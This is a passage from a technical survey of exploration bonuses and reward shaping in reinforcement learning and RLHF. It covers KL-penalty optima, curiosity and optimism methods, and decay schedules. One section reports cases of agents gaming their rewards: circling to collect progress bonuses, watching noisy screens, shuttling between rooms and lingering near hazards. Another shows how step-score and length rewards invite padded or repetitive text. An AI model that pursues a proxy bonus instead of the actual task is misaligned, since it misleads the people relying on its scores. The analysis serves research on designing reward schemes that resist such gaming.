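The same reasoning extends to agents that use tools. In *HARNESSMDP*, Yi and Song (2026) train a controller that decides when a language-model agent should retrieve information, check its work, revise or submit. They prove that potential-based bonuses leave the optimal controller unchanged, but that a bonus for a particular action can change it. Suppose an agent can submit an answer of quality 1.0 at once, or run a needless check first and end with 0.95. A bonus of 0.1 for checking makes the check optimal. Yi and Song use no such bonuses and train only on the quality of the final result.

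Most novelty bonuses for text change during training. Different responses almost never share a long prefix, so a visit count has to treat similar responses as the same. *CDE* describes an attempt to do this by sorting numerical summaries of the model's reasoning into groups. Most responses fell into the same group or neighbouring ones, so the counts hardly distinguished them. The usual alternatives are prediction errors and the model's own probabilities, both of which change as the model trains. For these bonuses, B is the total at a given moment in training, and the optimum changes whenever the differences in B change.

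### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, a model with a bonus and a KL penalty maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[\,r(y) + B(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

To find the maximum, define a candidate policy

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)+B(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r + B = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this into J leaves

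$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the one optimal policy. Under it, the odds between two responses are

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{B(y_1)-B(y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

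If both responses have the same total bonus, the last factor is 1 and their odds don't change. Any difference in bonus, however small, changes the odds, because the optimal policy under a KL penalty gives some probability to every response that the reference policy can produce. In the thermostat example, by contrast, a bonus of 0.5 did no harm because it was too small to make another policy the best one.

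Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, β is 0.05, and their rewards are 1.0 and 0.9. Without a bonus, the odds in favour of the better response are e^(0.1/0.05) = e², which gives it a probability of 88 per cent. If the worse response earns a total bonus of 0.2 and the better one earns none, the odds become e^(−0.1/0.05) = e^(−2), and the better response's probability falls to 12 per cent.

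A bonus of 0.2 represents a very slight human preference. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a response that scores 0.2 higher is preferred 55 per cent of the time. But dividing the bonus by β makes it 20 times larger, so it changes the model's odds of choosing one response over the other by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. Even a bonus of 0.01 would lower the better response's probability from 88 to 86 per cent. With β doubled, the 0.2 bonus causes a smaller drop, from 73 to 27 per cent, but only because doubling β weakens the reward and the bonus equally.

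The base objective, reward minus KL penalty, falls less than the change in behaviour suggests. If the total bonus varies by at most w between responses to a prompt, the new policy falls at most w short of the old optimum, because it maximises the base objective plus the bonus, and so its loss cannot exceed the extra bonus it collects. In the example, w is 0.2 and the loss is 0.076. The average reward drops from 0.988 to 0.912, although the model now gives the worse response more than seven times as often as the better one.

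The KL penalty doesn't correct for any of this. Training with the bonus B has the same optimum as training without it and replacing the reference policy π_ref with one proportional to π_ref·exp(B/β). In the example, the new reference policy would favour the worse response by 55 to 1 before the reward had any influence.

An entropy bonus, −α log π(y|x), needs its own calculation because it depends on the policy. Adding it to the objective and solving in the same way gives

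$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\alpha+\beta}\right).$$

An entropy bonus flattens the reference policy and weakens the effect of the reward. With α = 0.05, the better response in the example has a probability of 73 per cent instead of 88. The bonus cannot reverse the order of two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, but while it is on, it moves probability towards the worse one.

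### A curiosity bonus in the reward

The most direct way to use a bonus is to add it to the reward. Sun and colleagues do this in their method, CD-RLHF, with a version of the Intrinsic Curiosity Module that takes its features from the reference model's last layer. The bonus for a token is

$$i_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the token is the model's most probable choice,}\\[2pt] \tfrac12\,\lVert \hat\varphi(s_{t+1}) - \varphi(s_{t+1})\rVert & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

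where φ stands for the true features and φ̂ for the prediction. About 20 per cent of tokens qualify. After rescaling, the bonus enters the reward with a weight between 0.04 and 0.08, next to a KL penalty with β = 0.05 or 0.1.

Before rescaling, total bonuses differ between responses: one that always takes the most probable token gets no bonus, and each less probable token adds to the total. The rescaling also subtracts the average bonus, apparently within each response, which would make every total zero and seem to satisfy the condition. The training algorithm, PPO, can still favour novel tokens because it credits a token only with rewards that come at or after it. A novel token near the end raises the average and so lowers the bonuses of earlier tokens, but PPO does not count that reduction against the novel token.

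Sun and colleagues tested Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion on summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR) and following general instructions (UltraFeedback). The bonus raised the share of distinct word sequences in all eight combinations of model and task. For the larger Llama model, the share rose from 0.23 to 0.29 on summaries and from 0.18 to 0.22 on instructions. The average reward-model score rose in five combinations, stayed the same in one, and fell in two, by 0.01 and 0.03.

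Giving the bonus on every token lowered the smaller Gemma model's score on summaries from 0.95 to 0.88 and did not make its output more varied.

### What an unchanged score can show

A policy can change even when its average base reward stays stable. In the two-response example, an almost complete reversal lowered the average by only 0.076 points, and would not have lowered it at all if the two rewards had been equal. The designer of a diversity bonus may want this kind of change, since it spreads probability over equally good responses. But the average would also stay stable if the model had come to prefer odd responses that happen to score well.

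A policy can have a higher average score and still do worse on the full base objective, because the score leaves out the KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy.

An outside judge is better evidence of quality than the reward model used in training. GPT-4 gave all four instruction-trained models a higher overall score on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions, with the bonus than without it. The gains ranged from 0.10 to 0.47 points out of ten. GPT-4 also compared summaries from the larger Llama model and preferred the version trained with the bonus in 27 of 50 cases, which is close to an even split. The reward model had already picked the best of ten summaries from each version, so this result does not apply to typical summaries. The human evaluators judged only which set of responses was more diverse.

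Averages can hide problems that are visible in individual outputs. Sun and colleagues print summaries of a post by a 23-year-old linguistics graduate who is considering a degree in speech-language pathology. One of the five summaries from the model with the bonus specifies the writer's sex, which the post never mentions, and contains the word "grearndschools". Another includes a made-up interest in "SPEECH/PHARM/PEDIATRIC psychology". The five summaries from the model without the bonus contain no comparable inventions. One post is weak evidence, but a bonus for improbable tokens would be expected to cause errors like these.

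### A cap that works for right and wrong answers

*CDE* limits the damage with a cap. If b is the average negative log-probability of the response's tokens, the shaped reward is

$$\tilde r = r + \omega\,\min\!\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\; c\,b\right),$$

where ω is the weight of the bonus, c sets its scale and κ sets the cap. The method trains on maths problems with an automatic checker, so there is no learned reward. Suppose that the checker gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and that ω/κ is 0.2. Correct answers then earn between 1 and 1.2, and wrong answers between −1 and −0.8. The bonus can reorder the correct answers among themselves, but it can never lift a wrong answer above a correct one.

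The reordering can be useful within each group. The paper proves that the bonus gives the largest relative boost to surprising answers among the correct ones and cuts confident answers most among the wrong ones. On four maths benchmarks, the average accuracy of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 48.2 to 50.6 per cent.

The same cap gives much less protection with a learned reward, because good responses can have very similar scores. If two responses score 1.0 and 0.9, a cap of 20 per cent allows a bonus to raise the second to 1.08, which is more than the first scores without a bonus. Learned scores also have no natural zero, so adding 10 to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged but raises the cap on these two responses from about 0.2 to about 2.2. A cap for a learned reward has to depend on the differences between scores rather than their size.

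### Why novel responses mislead a reward model

A novelty bonus moves the policy towards responses unlike those that people have compared, where the reward model makes larger errors. Training favours responses whose scores are too high over those whose scores are too low, so these errors do not average out.

A simple model shows roughly how large this effect is. Suppose that all responses are equally good, and that the reward model's errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s over the reference policy's responses. Weighting each response by exp(error/β), as the optimal policy does, shifts the average error to s²/β, so doubling s quadruples the average error. With β = 0.05, familiar responses with s = 0.05 are overrated by 0.05 on average, and unusual ones with s = 0.1 by 0.2.

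If unusual responses make up 1 per cent of the reference policy's output, the optimal policy without a bonus produces them about 4 per cent of the time. A total bonus of 0.2 for each unusual response raises this to 71 per cent, and the average overrating across all responses rises from 0.06 to 0.16. The average score therefore rises by 0.10 even though the responses are no better.

The figures depend on the assumptions, but any policy optimised for high scores will favour overrated responses, and it will find more of them where the reward model's errors are larger. New comparisons could reveal these errors, but CD-RLHF keeps the reward model fixed while the policy trains, so overrated responses keep their scores.

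### A bonus in the reward model's loss

Online RLHF collects comparisons as training goes on. Each round trains a reward model on all the comparisons so far, trains the policy on that reward model, and samples new responses for people or another model to compare.

This allows a different kind of exploration, called *optimism*. *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) explains it with two reward models that fit the existing comparisons equally well but disagree about a response that nobody has compared. Optimism means choosing the reward model with the higher top score. The policy then tends to produce the uncompared response, and a new comparison shows whether the high score was right.

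Their method is called SELM. VPO, from Cen and colleagues, and XPO, from *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024), use the same idea. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, reduce all three to one formula, in which the reward model minimises

$$\ell(r,\mathcal{D}) - \lambda J^*(r), \qquad J^*(r) = \max_\pi J(r,\pi).$$

Here ℓ is the usual training loss on the comparisons 𝒟, J(r, π) is the average reward minus the KL penalty, and λ is the weight of the bonus. The bonus shifts the learned reward toward reward models under which some policy could achieve a very high J. The policy receives no separate bonus, so the total-bonus condition does not apply.

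An optimistic bonus helps only if someone checks the responses it leads to. When no new comparisons will be collected, Cen and colleagues therefore reverse the sign of the bonus, so that training favours reward models that predict lower rewards.

In practice, all three methods skip the separate reward model and use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). If policy π is optimal for reward r, then r equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. DPO substitutes this expression for r in the reward model's loss and trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

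### Where the bonus cancels out

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* proves that the common formula has no effect under the usual KL penalty. The derivation of the optimum gives J*(r) = β log Z for each prompt, where Z is the sum of π_ref·exp(r/β) over all responses. Putting in DPO's expression for r gives

$$\beta\log\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \beta\log\sum_y\pi(y) = \beta\log 1 = 0.$$

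The bonus is zero for every policy, so it can't favour one over another. This is because comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. A reward model can raise J* by adding a constant to all its scores, which does not change the policy.

Under some other penalties, the bonus discourages exploration. With the *forward* KL divergence, which swaps the two policies, the same formula rewards a high average of log(π/π_ref) over the reference policy's responses. That average equals −D_KL(π_ref‖π), which is highest when the two policies are identical, so the bonus pulls the policy back towards the reference. The paper proves a similar result for a broad family of divergences.

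These proofs concern a different formula from the one in the earlier papers, so they don't contradict those papers' guarantees. Cen and colleagues had already noticed the free constant, and they remove it by requiring the reward to average zero over the responses of a fixed *calibration policy*, π_cal. The bonus then becomes the average of −β log(π/π_ref) over those responses, so it lowers the probability of those responses. Zhang and colleagues subtract the average reward of the reference policy's responses, which also cancels any constant. The remaining term, +β D_KL(π_ref‖π), pushes the policy away from the reference. XPO's practical bonus has the same effect. According to the newer paper's appendix, such adjustments make the earlier methods work but do not carry over to other divergences.

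Suppose people have compared responses A and B to a prompt, but never C. The comparisons determine only the ratio between the probabilities of A and B. The common formula adds no information about C, whereas the adjusted bonus, with A and B as the calibration responses, grows as both become less likely, and C gains the probability they lose. No comparison limits this shift, so a small λ, a short training run or an assumed bound on the reward has to limit it.

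The newer paper also objects that VPO in practice calibrates with the losing responses from comparisons, whose average reward is not zero. This objection is weaker than it looks, because one can choose the free constant in the reward to make any given policy's average zero. A more serious gap is that the theory assumes a calibration policy chosen independently of the algorithm, whereas the losing responses change with the model that produces them.

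### What the guarantees cover

Cen and colleagues prove their guarantee for reward models that are linear in a fixed set of features. In each round, they measure how far the policy falls short of the best possible value of true reward minus KL penalty. Over T rounds, these shortfalls add up to at most a constant multiple of √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall tends to zero. The bonus changes how the policy explores but not the objective it eventually optimises, because λ grows only about as fast as √T while every new comparison adds a full term to the loss.

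The bound is extremely loose for realistic settings because it includes the factor exp(2C + C/β), where C limits the size of the reward model's parameters. With C = 1 and β = 0.05, this factor is e²², or about 3.6 billion. In toy problems with β = 1 or 5, VPO did slightly worse than its baseline for the first 100 rounds and better in the long run, provided λ was well chosen. The guarantee for SELM covers a theoretical variant that Zhang and colleagues describe as closer to XPO than to the algorithm they ran.

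An average over many rounds also provides little guarantee about the last one. The final policy is still trained with the bonus in its loss, and no later comparisons can correct it. Zhang and colleagues used the bonus in all three rounds of training. Training the final policy with λ = 0 would remove the bonus from its loss, but the bonus would still have influenced the data collected earlier.

In the SELM experiments, the bonus brought a modest gain. SELM raised a Zephyr model's length-corrected win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark from 8.0 to 24.3 per cent. The same training without the bonus reached 22.2 per cent, so the bonus accounts for about 2 of the 16 points gained.

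*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* compares the methods over three rounds from the same starting models. The scores are win rates against the starting model on held-out prompts, in per cent:

| Training method | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| Common formula, unadjusted | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| SELM | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| XPO | 79.7 | 72.4 |
| VPO | 78.6 | 71.6 |
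| General Exploratory Bonus, three versions | 79.7–81.0 | 74.3–75.0 |

The unadjusted formula gives exactly the same results as using no bonus, as expected from the proof. SELM, XPO and VPO each beat plain DPO on one model and lose to it on the other.

The new bonuses do better in this test. They follow a stricter design rule, which requires the bonus to push hardest towards responses the model rarely samples. One version rewards the policy for giving low probability to responses that lost their comparisons. The evidence that this makes output more varied is weak, since the share of distinct word pairs was 0.270 without a bonus and between 0.269 and 0.274 with one. A test on maths problems that the starting model rarely solved is more convincing. On three benchmarks, the average share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 57 per cent to between 62 and 63.

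### Bonuses that only affect the data

A developer can also use a bonus only to choose which responses to compare, then train the final policy on the resulting reward model without a bonus. The method of choosing comparisons still affects the learned preferences when the number of comparisons is limited. It would make no difference given enough comparisons of every kind and a sufficiently flexible reward model.

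How responses are paired matters as well as how novel they are. Chen and colleagues explain that a comparison gives little information when one response is far better than the other. Suppose two responses have true rewards of 6 and 5, and a response from the reference policy has a reward of 0. People would prefer the first response to the reference response 99.8 per cent of the time, and the second 99.3 per cent of the time. Showing which of the two is better, by a margin of two standard errors, would take about 2,000 of these comparisons for each. If the two were compared directly, people would prefer the better one 73 per cent of the time, and about 15 comparisons would be enough.

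This is why the known guarantees for online RLHF, including those for SELM, VPO and XPO, worsen exponentially as the range of rewards grows. Chen and colleagues replace the bonus for high reward with one for a high predicted chance of beating a second policy, which they update at intervals to keep the two closely matched. They prove that the number of comparisons their method needs grows only polynomially with the range of rewards.

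A bonus also determines where the reward model is accurate. If a developer can collect 1,000 comparisons and errors shrink with the square root of the number of comparisons, a bonus that shifts the mix from 900 ordinary and 100 unusual responses to 500 of each cuts errors on unusual responses by more than half and raises errors on ordinary ones by about a third. The shift is worthwhile if later training will push the policy towards unusual responses, because overrated responses there would do the most harm. If the finished model will mostly write ordinary responses, the shift makes the reward model less accurate on the responses that matter.

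The rule for storing comparisons also affects the outcome. In each round of SELM, a ranking model orders one new response and two existing ones, and training keeps only the best and the worst of the three. The next policy therefore learns from a novel response only if it ranked best or worst.

Optimism also relies on the new labels being right. Zhang and colleagues used a ranking model with 0.4 billion parameters instead of people to label responses, and it can be wrong about unusual responses for the same reasons as any other reward model. If it overrates them, the new comparisons confirm the learned reward's error instead of correcting it.

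## Recorded cases of agents pursuing the bonus instead of the task

An agent trained with a bonus can do badly at its task for two reasons. The bonus may have moved the optimum, so that neglecting the task yields more total reward than doing it, or it may have left the optimum in place but made learning slower or less stable. More training makes performance worse in the first case, but often helps an agent that is merely slow to learn. Telling these cases apart requires a long record of the base return and a control run, and several of the best-known cases lack one or the other.

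### Rewards for progress

In the standard historical example, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated rider to balance a bicycle while steering it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*). They gave the agent a bonus for progress towards the goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus indefinitely. Part of each loop brought the bicycle closer to the goal and earned the bonus, while the rest carried no penalty. A drawing of the rider's path reveals the fault, and adding up the bonus around one loop would have predicted it. A year later, Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" of this kind to bonuses that are not potential-based.

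Harutyunyan and colleagues provide better evidence that such a bonus changes which policy is optimal. On their 20 × 20 grid, a simplified bicycle problem, the agent with the plain bonus got worse as it trained, whereas an agent that was only learning slowly would have improved.

Their other experiment shows that a bonus can change which policy is optimal without the change showing in the task's score. A cart had to keep a pole upright, and the agent earned a bonus for moving the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. The base reward only penalised dropping the pole, so holding it perfectly still was as good as any other policy. But a pole that never leans earns no bonus, so the combined reward favoured letting it rock from side to side. The agent with this bonus did much better at its task than its counterpart on the grid, because it had to keep the pole up to continue collecting the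 bonus.

The fault in the bicycle experiment has recurred in recent work. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write bonuses in code for agents in small grid worlds. In one world, DoorKey-8×8, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One bonus gave the agent a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles to accumulate reward and completed the task only about 5 per cent of the time.

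Calculating the bound for repeated bonuses would have shown this risk in advance. Training used γ = 0.99, so moving forward on every step is worth up to 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2. Even if the agent spends half its steps turning, it gets about 1, which equals the maximum goal reward. The goal reward also comes late, after the agent has found the key and the door.

By the arithmetic, circling was probably optimal, and the agent did circle, but its 5 per cent success rate does not show that the bonus made it worse. Without any bonus, agents succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time, because they hardly ever found the goal by chance. The task was learnable, since a bonus designed by people raised the success rate to 100 per cent.

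### Paying once or paying every time

Wang and colleagues contrast bonuses for every step with one-time bonuses for milestones, such as 0.2 for picking up the key. Their generated code can record what has happened in an episode, so it can give each milestone bonus only once. The key bonus then adds at most 0.2 to the return. If the agent received it on every pick-up, it could drop the key and pick it up again forever, which would add 0.2 × 50.25, or about 10.

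Wang and colleagues point out that a milestone bonus can still change which policy is optimal. Suppose the door is already open and the agent can reach a goal worth 1 in 10 steps, or in 20 steps if it fetches the key on the way. With γ = 0.99, the direct route returns 0.90. The detour returns 0.82 from the goal and, if the agent picks up the key on the tenth step, another 0.18 from the bonus, for a total of 1.00. The agent will therefore fetch a key it does not need. The loss in base return is only 0.09, and it could never exceed the undiscounted bonus of 0.2, because the agent gives up base return only when the bonus makes up for it. A bonus given at every step can cause a larger loss.

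Wang and colleagues used an automatic warning to catch agents that collect a bonus without doing the task. It fired when the average shaped return was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20 per cent, and the language model then revised its code. The warning caught some real faults but also gave false alarms, because an agent halfway to learning a hard task can look the same as one that is only collecting the bonus. On the KeyCorridor task, switching the warning off raised the average success rate from 71 to 100 per cent, although there were only three runs with it and three without. On walking and running tasks, which have no success criterion, the recorded success rate was always zero. The warning fired every time, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

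Describing the fault in advance seems to help. Agents succeeded on KeyCorridor 71 per cent of the time when the instructions for revising the code listed common mistakes, compared with 12 per cent when the instructions gave only the success rate and average reward. This result is more reliable than the one for switching off the warning because it comes from ten runs with each set of instructions.

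### Unpredictable screens

A prediction-error bonus usually fades as the predictor learns, but it persists where the outcome is random, because even a perfect predictor of a fair coin is wrong half the time. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which an agent finds a television showing static and never stops watching.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained an agent in a nine-room maze. It started in one room and received a reward of 1 for reaching the room furthest away. Without a bonus, it never found the goal. With a prediction-error bonus, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the television to a random channel.

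The television drastically slowed learning, as the base reward curves showed. One of the two bonuses tested used features from ICM, which are meant to leave out anything the agent cannot affect. That filter does not help here because the agent's own action changes the channel, which gives the features a reason to include the screen.

In some of the longer runs, the agent eventually reached the goal consistently, so the television had only delayed it. In the other runs, the agent might have needed more time or might have settled on watching television, and the published curves don't show which. With γ = 0.99, a screen that gives a bonus of b on every step forever is worth 100b, so it can outweigh the goal once b is above about 0.01. But b is hard to know from the settings, because the researchers divided the bonus by a running estimate of how much its returns varied. A designer would have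 to log the rescaled bonus in front of the screen after long exposure and check whether it had stopped falling.

A stronger case came from Montezuma's Revenge, a game with no television in it. In their paper on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues tested a bonus for errors in predicting the next state. After training had settled, they saw the agent moving back and forth between two rooms. The cause was *sticky actions*, a common precaution against agents memorising a sequence of moves. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* explains that the game sometimes repeats the agent's last action in place of the current one. An agent near the edge of a room therefore cannot predict whether its next step will take it into the other room, and it can keep earning the bonus by crossing back and forth.

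The paper also trained agents without a bonus, and agents with the RND bonus. The final average scores on six games were:

| Game | No bonus | Next-state prediction error | RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 |

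On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the prediction-error bonus scored about a sixth as much as the agent with no bonus. It had settled into a behaviour that earns a bonus without limit, although a policy with a much higher base return was available. This is good evidence that the bonus changed which policy was optimal, though a learning algorithm can also get stuck on a policy that is not optimal for either reward. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Private Eye and Pitfall!. In Venture, the same bonus raised the score from zero to 1,712, so a failure on one game does not show that the bonus is bad in general.

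RND was meant to solve the problem by removing randomness from the prediction target, but *Beyond Surprise* (2023) gives reason to doubt OpenAI's claim that it is immune. Agents in the experiment were placed in a maze with a random layout and carried a television with them, so "watch TV" was always an available action. The RND bonus was highest when they watched, probably because every frame of static is a new image. The correct output for each image is fixed, but the second network has not seen that image before and keeps making errors.

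That test included an agent with no bonus, which the television could not distract. It scored 0.85, and only one agent with a bonus scored higher, at 0.90. That agent used RND with an added memory that rewards new kinds of surprise rather than large surprises. The bonus was hardly needed in this maze, but no agent succeeded without one in the nine-room maze. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still describes robust exploration around such distractions as an open problem and proposes rewarding learning progress, which static does not provide.

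*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) offers a way to predict these failures. It defines the value of information as the increase in the best achievable return due to what the agent has learned. Exploring an empty part of a maze has value because it narrows the search. Watching static earns a large bonus but has no value, because no future decision depends on it. The opposite bonus, for accurate predictions, fails for the same reason. It can lead an agent to sit in front of a blank wall, where it predicts perfectly and learns nothing.

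A bonus can also raise the score by accident. Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone, and they still scored higher than random play in 70 to 75 per cent of 48 Atari games, depending on the features used. In Bowling, according to OpenAI, the agent played better than agents trained on a capped version of the score, probably because strikes set off a flashing scoreboard that is hard to predict. In Pong, it tried to prolong the game rather than win. A good score therefore does not prove that the agent is pursuing the score, and pursuing the bonus can stop producing a good score when the scoreboard or the opponent changes.

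### Lingering near hazards

Successful RND agents in Montezuma's Revenge often stayed near dangerous objects once they had collected all the rewards they could reliably obtain. They jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues noticed this by watching the agents play, and saw something similar in Pitfall!.

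They suggest that dangerous states stay novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent has little past experience of them. A novelty bonus rewards states that are rare because agents seldom survive there, just as it rewards states that are rare because they are undiscovered. To encourage exploration, the researchers also let the stream of bonuses continue past "game over", although the base return still ended there. Losing a life therefore set the agent back only by the time it needed to return to somewhere interesting.

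It is unclear whether the bonus moved the optimum. An agent with no more rewards within reach loses no base reward by jumping over a skull, so the bonus might only have chosen between equally good policies. It would have done harm if the jumping kept the agent from rewards it could otherwise have found. The observation is qualitative, with no count of how often the agents lingered or how much reward they lost by it, and their average score was more than three times that of agents without the bonus. There would have been reason to suspect a problem in advance if the rescaled bonus near hazards was still large late in training, or if an episode's bonus total depended on how long the agent stayed there.

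### A bonus tuned on one game

Montezuma's Revenge became the usual test for exploration bonuses, which left open whether they helped elsewhere. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, compared several bonuses, using the same learning algorithm and 200 million frames of play for each. They tuned each bonus for the best final score on Montezuma's Revenge, then kept those settings for other Atari games. The baseline was ε-greedy exploration, which picks a random action a small fraction of the time and adds no bonus.

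On Montezuma's Revenge, the baseline did poorly. The other methods consistently reached 2,500 points, and the best, a bonus based on estimated visit counts, reached 5,000. On the other games with sparse rewards, agents with a bonus did about as well as the baseline, except on Gravitar, where the baseline was clearly better than the rest.

On games where rewards are easy to find, the visit-count bonus that had done best on Montezuma's Revenge did worse than the baseline on every game except Seaquest. RND and ICM only matched the baseline. NoisyNets, which explores by adding noise to the agent's network without changing the reward, consistently matched the baseline and sometimes beat it. The 2020 conference version, *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, warns that good results on a single domain can mislead.

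Taïga and colleagues suggest that bonuses do harm on easy games by skewing the reward, and the results for NoisyNets fit this explanation. But a bonus that wastes the agent's time on unneeded exploration would also lower its score after a fixed number of frames. Longer runs that also measure the bonus would help to tell these explanations apart. A designer could have predicted that the settings might not transfer between games, because the bound on the damage depends on the size of the bonus relative to the differences in base return, which vary by game.

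Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an RND bonus at three weights, with ten runs each, in DoorKey-5×5, a smaller version of the key-and-door task. Agents without a bonus succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time. With the bonus, they succeeded 100 per cent of the time at a weight of 0.01, 15 per cent at 0.1 and less than 5 per cent at 0.5. Agents did not solve the larger DoorKey-8×8, where they needed help with exploration, at any of the three weights.

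The sharp drop between 0.01 and 0.1 could mean that the optimum moved once the bonus outweighed the goal. Slow learning could also explain it, because the figures come from the last 100 of 3,000 episodes, and a novelty bonus in a tiny grid should eventually fade. In either case, a developer who had first run a control would have known that the task did not need a bonus.

### The same faults in text

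A language model cannot return to an earlier state, because even repeated text produces a new prefix. But a bonus that depends on the content of a step can give the same reward for each repetition. The distinction between bonuses given once and bonuses given every time therefore also applies to text.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a second model scores each step of a mathematical solution between 0 and 1, and the trainer adds these scores to a reward of 1 for a correct answer. A correct five-step solution with 0.9 per step receives 5.5. A response that restates the problem 20 times and never answers it receives 18 if the scoring model detects no errors in the restatements and gives each one 0.9. Empty steps can raise the total in the same way, because they contain no errors.

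The KL penalty does little to offset a gap this size. With β = 0.05, the difference of 12.5 multiplies the odds of the repetitive response by e²⁵⁰, so the reference policy would have to make that response less likely by at least the same factor to cancel the effect. Averaging the step scores instead of adding them keeps the bonus between 0 and 1. A wrong answer then cannot score higher than a correct one, although the bonus can still change which correct answers the model favours.

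Rewards for length have the same weakness. Suppose a model solves a problem 60 per cent of the time in 500 tokens, a correct answer earns 1, and each token earns 0.001. Its expected reward is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Filling a limit of 4,000 tokens earns 4.0 even if the answer is always wrong, and repetition is an easy way to fill it. In both examples, a developer could use the total-bonus check to predict the fault before training, or notice it during training by plotting the number of steps or tokens next to accuracy.

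An entropy bonus fails differently, because there are far more ways to write nonsense than to write sense. Consider responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. If about three tokens make sense at each position, there are 3¹⁰⁰, or about e¹¹⁰, sensible responses and about e¹⁰⁸² possible ones. With an entropy bonus of weight α and no KL penalty, the optimal policy weights each response by exp(r/α). If sensible responses score 10 points higher than nonsense, they make up most of the output only when

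$$\frac{10}{\alpha} > 1082 - 110, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \alpha < 0.0103.$$

For responses of 1,000 tokens, the threshold is a tenth as high, so a weight that is safe for short summaries could make incoherent text optimal for long ones.

A KL penalty helps, provided it is much stronger than the bonus. Suppose the reference policy gives nonsense tokens a combined probability of 0.1 per cent at each position, spread evenly over the vocabulary. Ignoring the reward, that probability rises to about 0.45 per cent at the optimum under both terms if the bonus weight α is a tenth of the penalty weight β, and to 80 per cent if the two weights are equal. In the second case, only the reward can lower it.

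Not every failure happens because the bonus moves the optimum. Çağatan and Akgün trained summarisation models without a KL penalty, and the models over-optimised the reward model whatever the weight of the entropy bonus. If a moved optimum were the cause, the effect should depend on that weight. This suggests that the failure came from unstable training and the missing penalty rather than the bonus itself.

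The curiosity bonus of Sun and colleagues is harder to classify. Giving it on every token lowered a small Gemma model's score on summaries. A bonus on every token changes the bonus totals, so it can change which policy is optimal, but it also adds noise to the training signal. The bonus was still on when training ended, so the final scores cannot show which effect lowered them.

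## What decay schedules guarantee

Developers who expect a bonus to cause problems often lower its weight to zero during training. The agent then finishes training on the base reward alone, and simple agents that keep exploring provably learn the optimal policy for that reward. The proof doesn't bound how long this takes, and it doesn't cover neural networks. Some training code also rescales rewards in a way that keeps the bonus at full strength while its weight falls.

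### Kinds of schedule

At step t, the agent trains on r + w_t·b, where r is the base reward, b is the bonus and w_t is its weight. Bahrpeyma classifies changing bonuses by what makes them change.

A *schedule-driven* weight depends only on the step count t. A linear schedule, w_t = max(0, 1 − t/T), reaches zero at step T. An exponential schedule, w_t = (1 − ρ)^t, approaches zero but never reaches it. Liang and colleagues used an exponential schedule in their robot experiments.

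An *experience-driven* bonus shrinks as the agent gathers data, even if its weight stays the same, and it has no preset end date. Visit-count and prediction-error bonuses are the usual examples.

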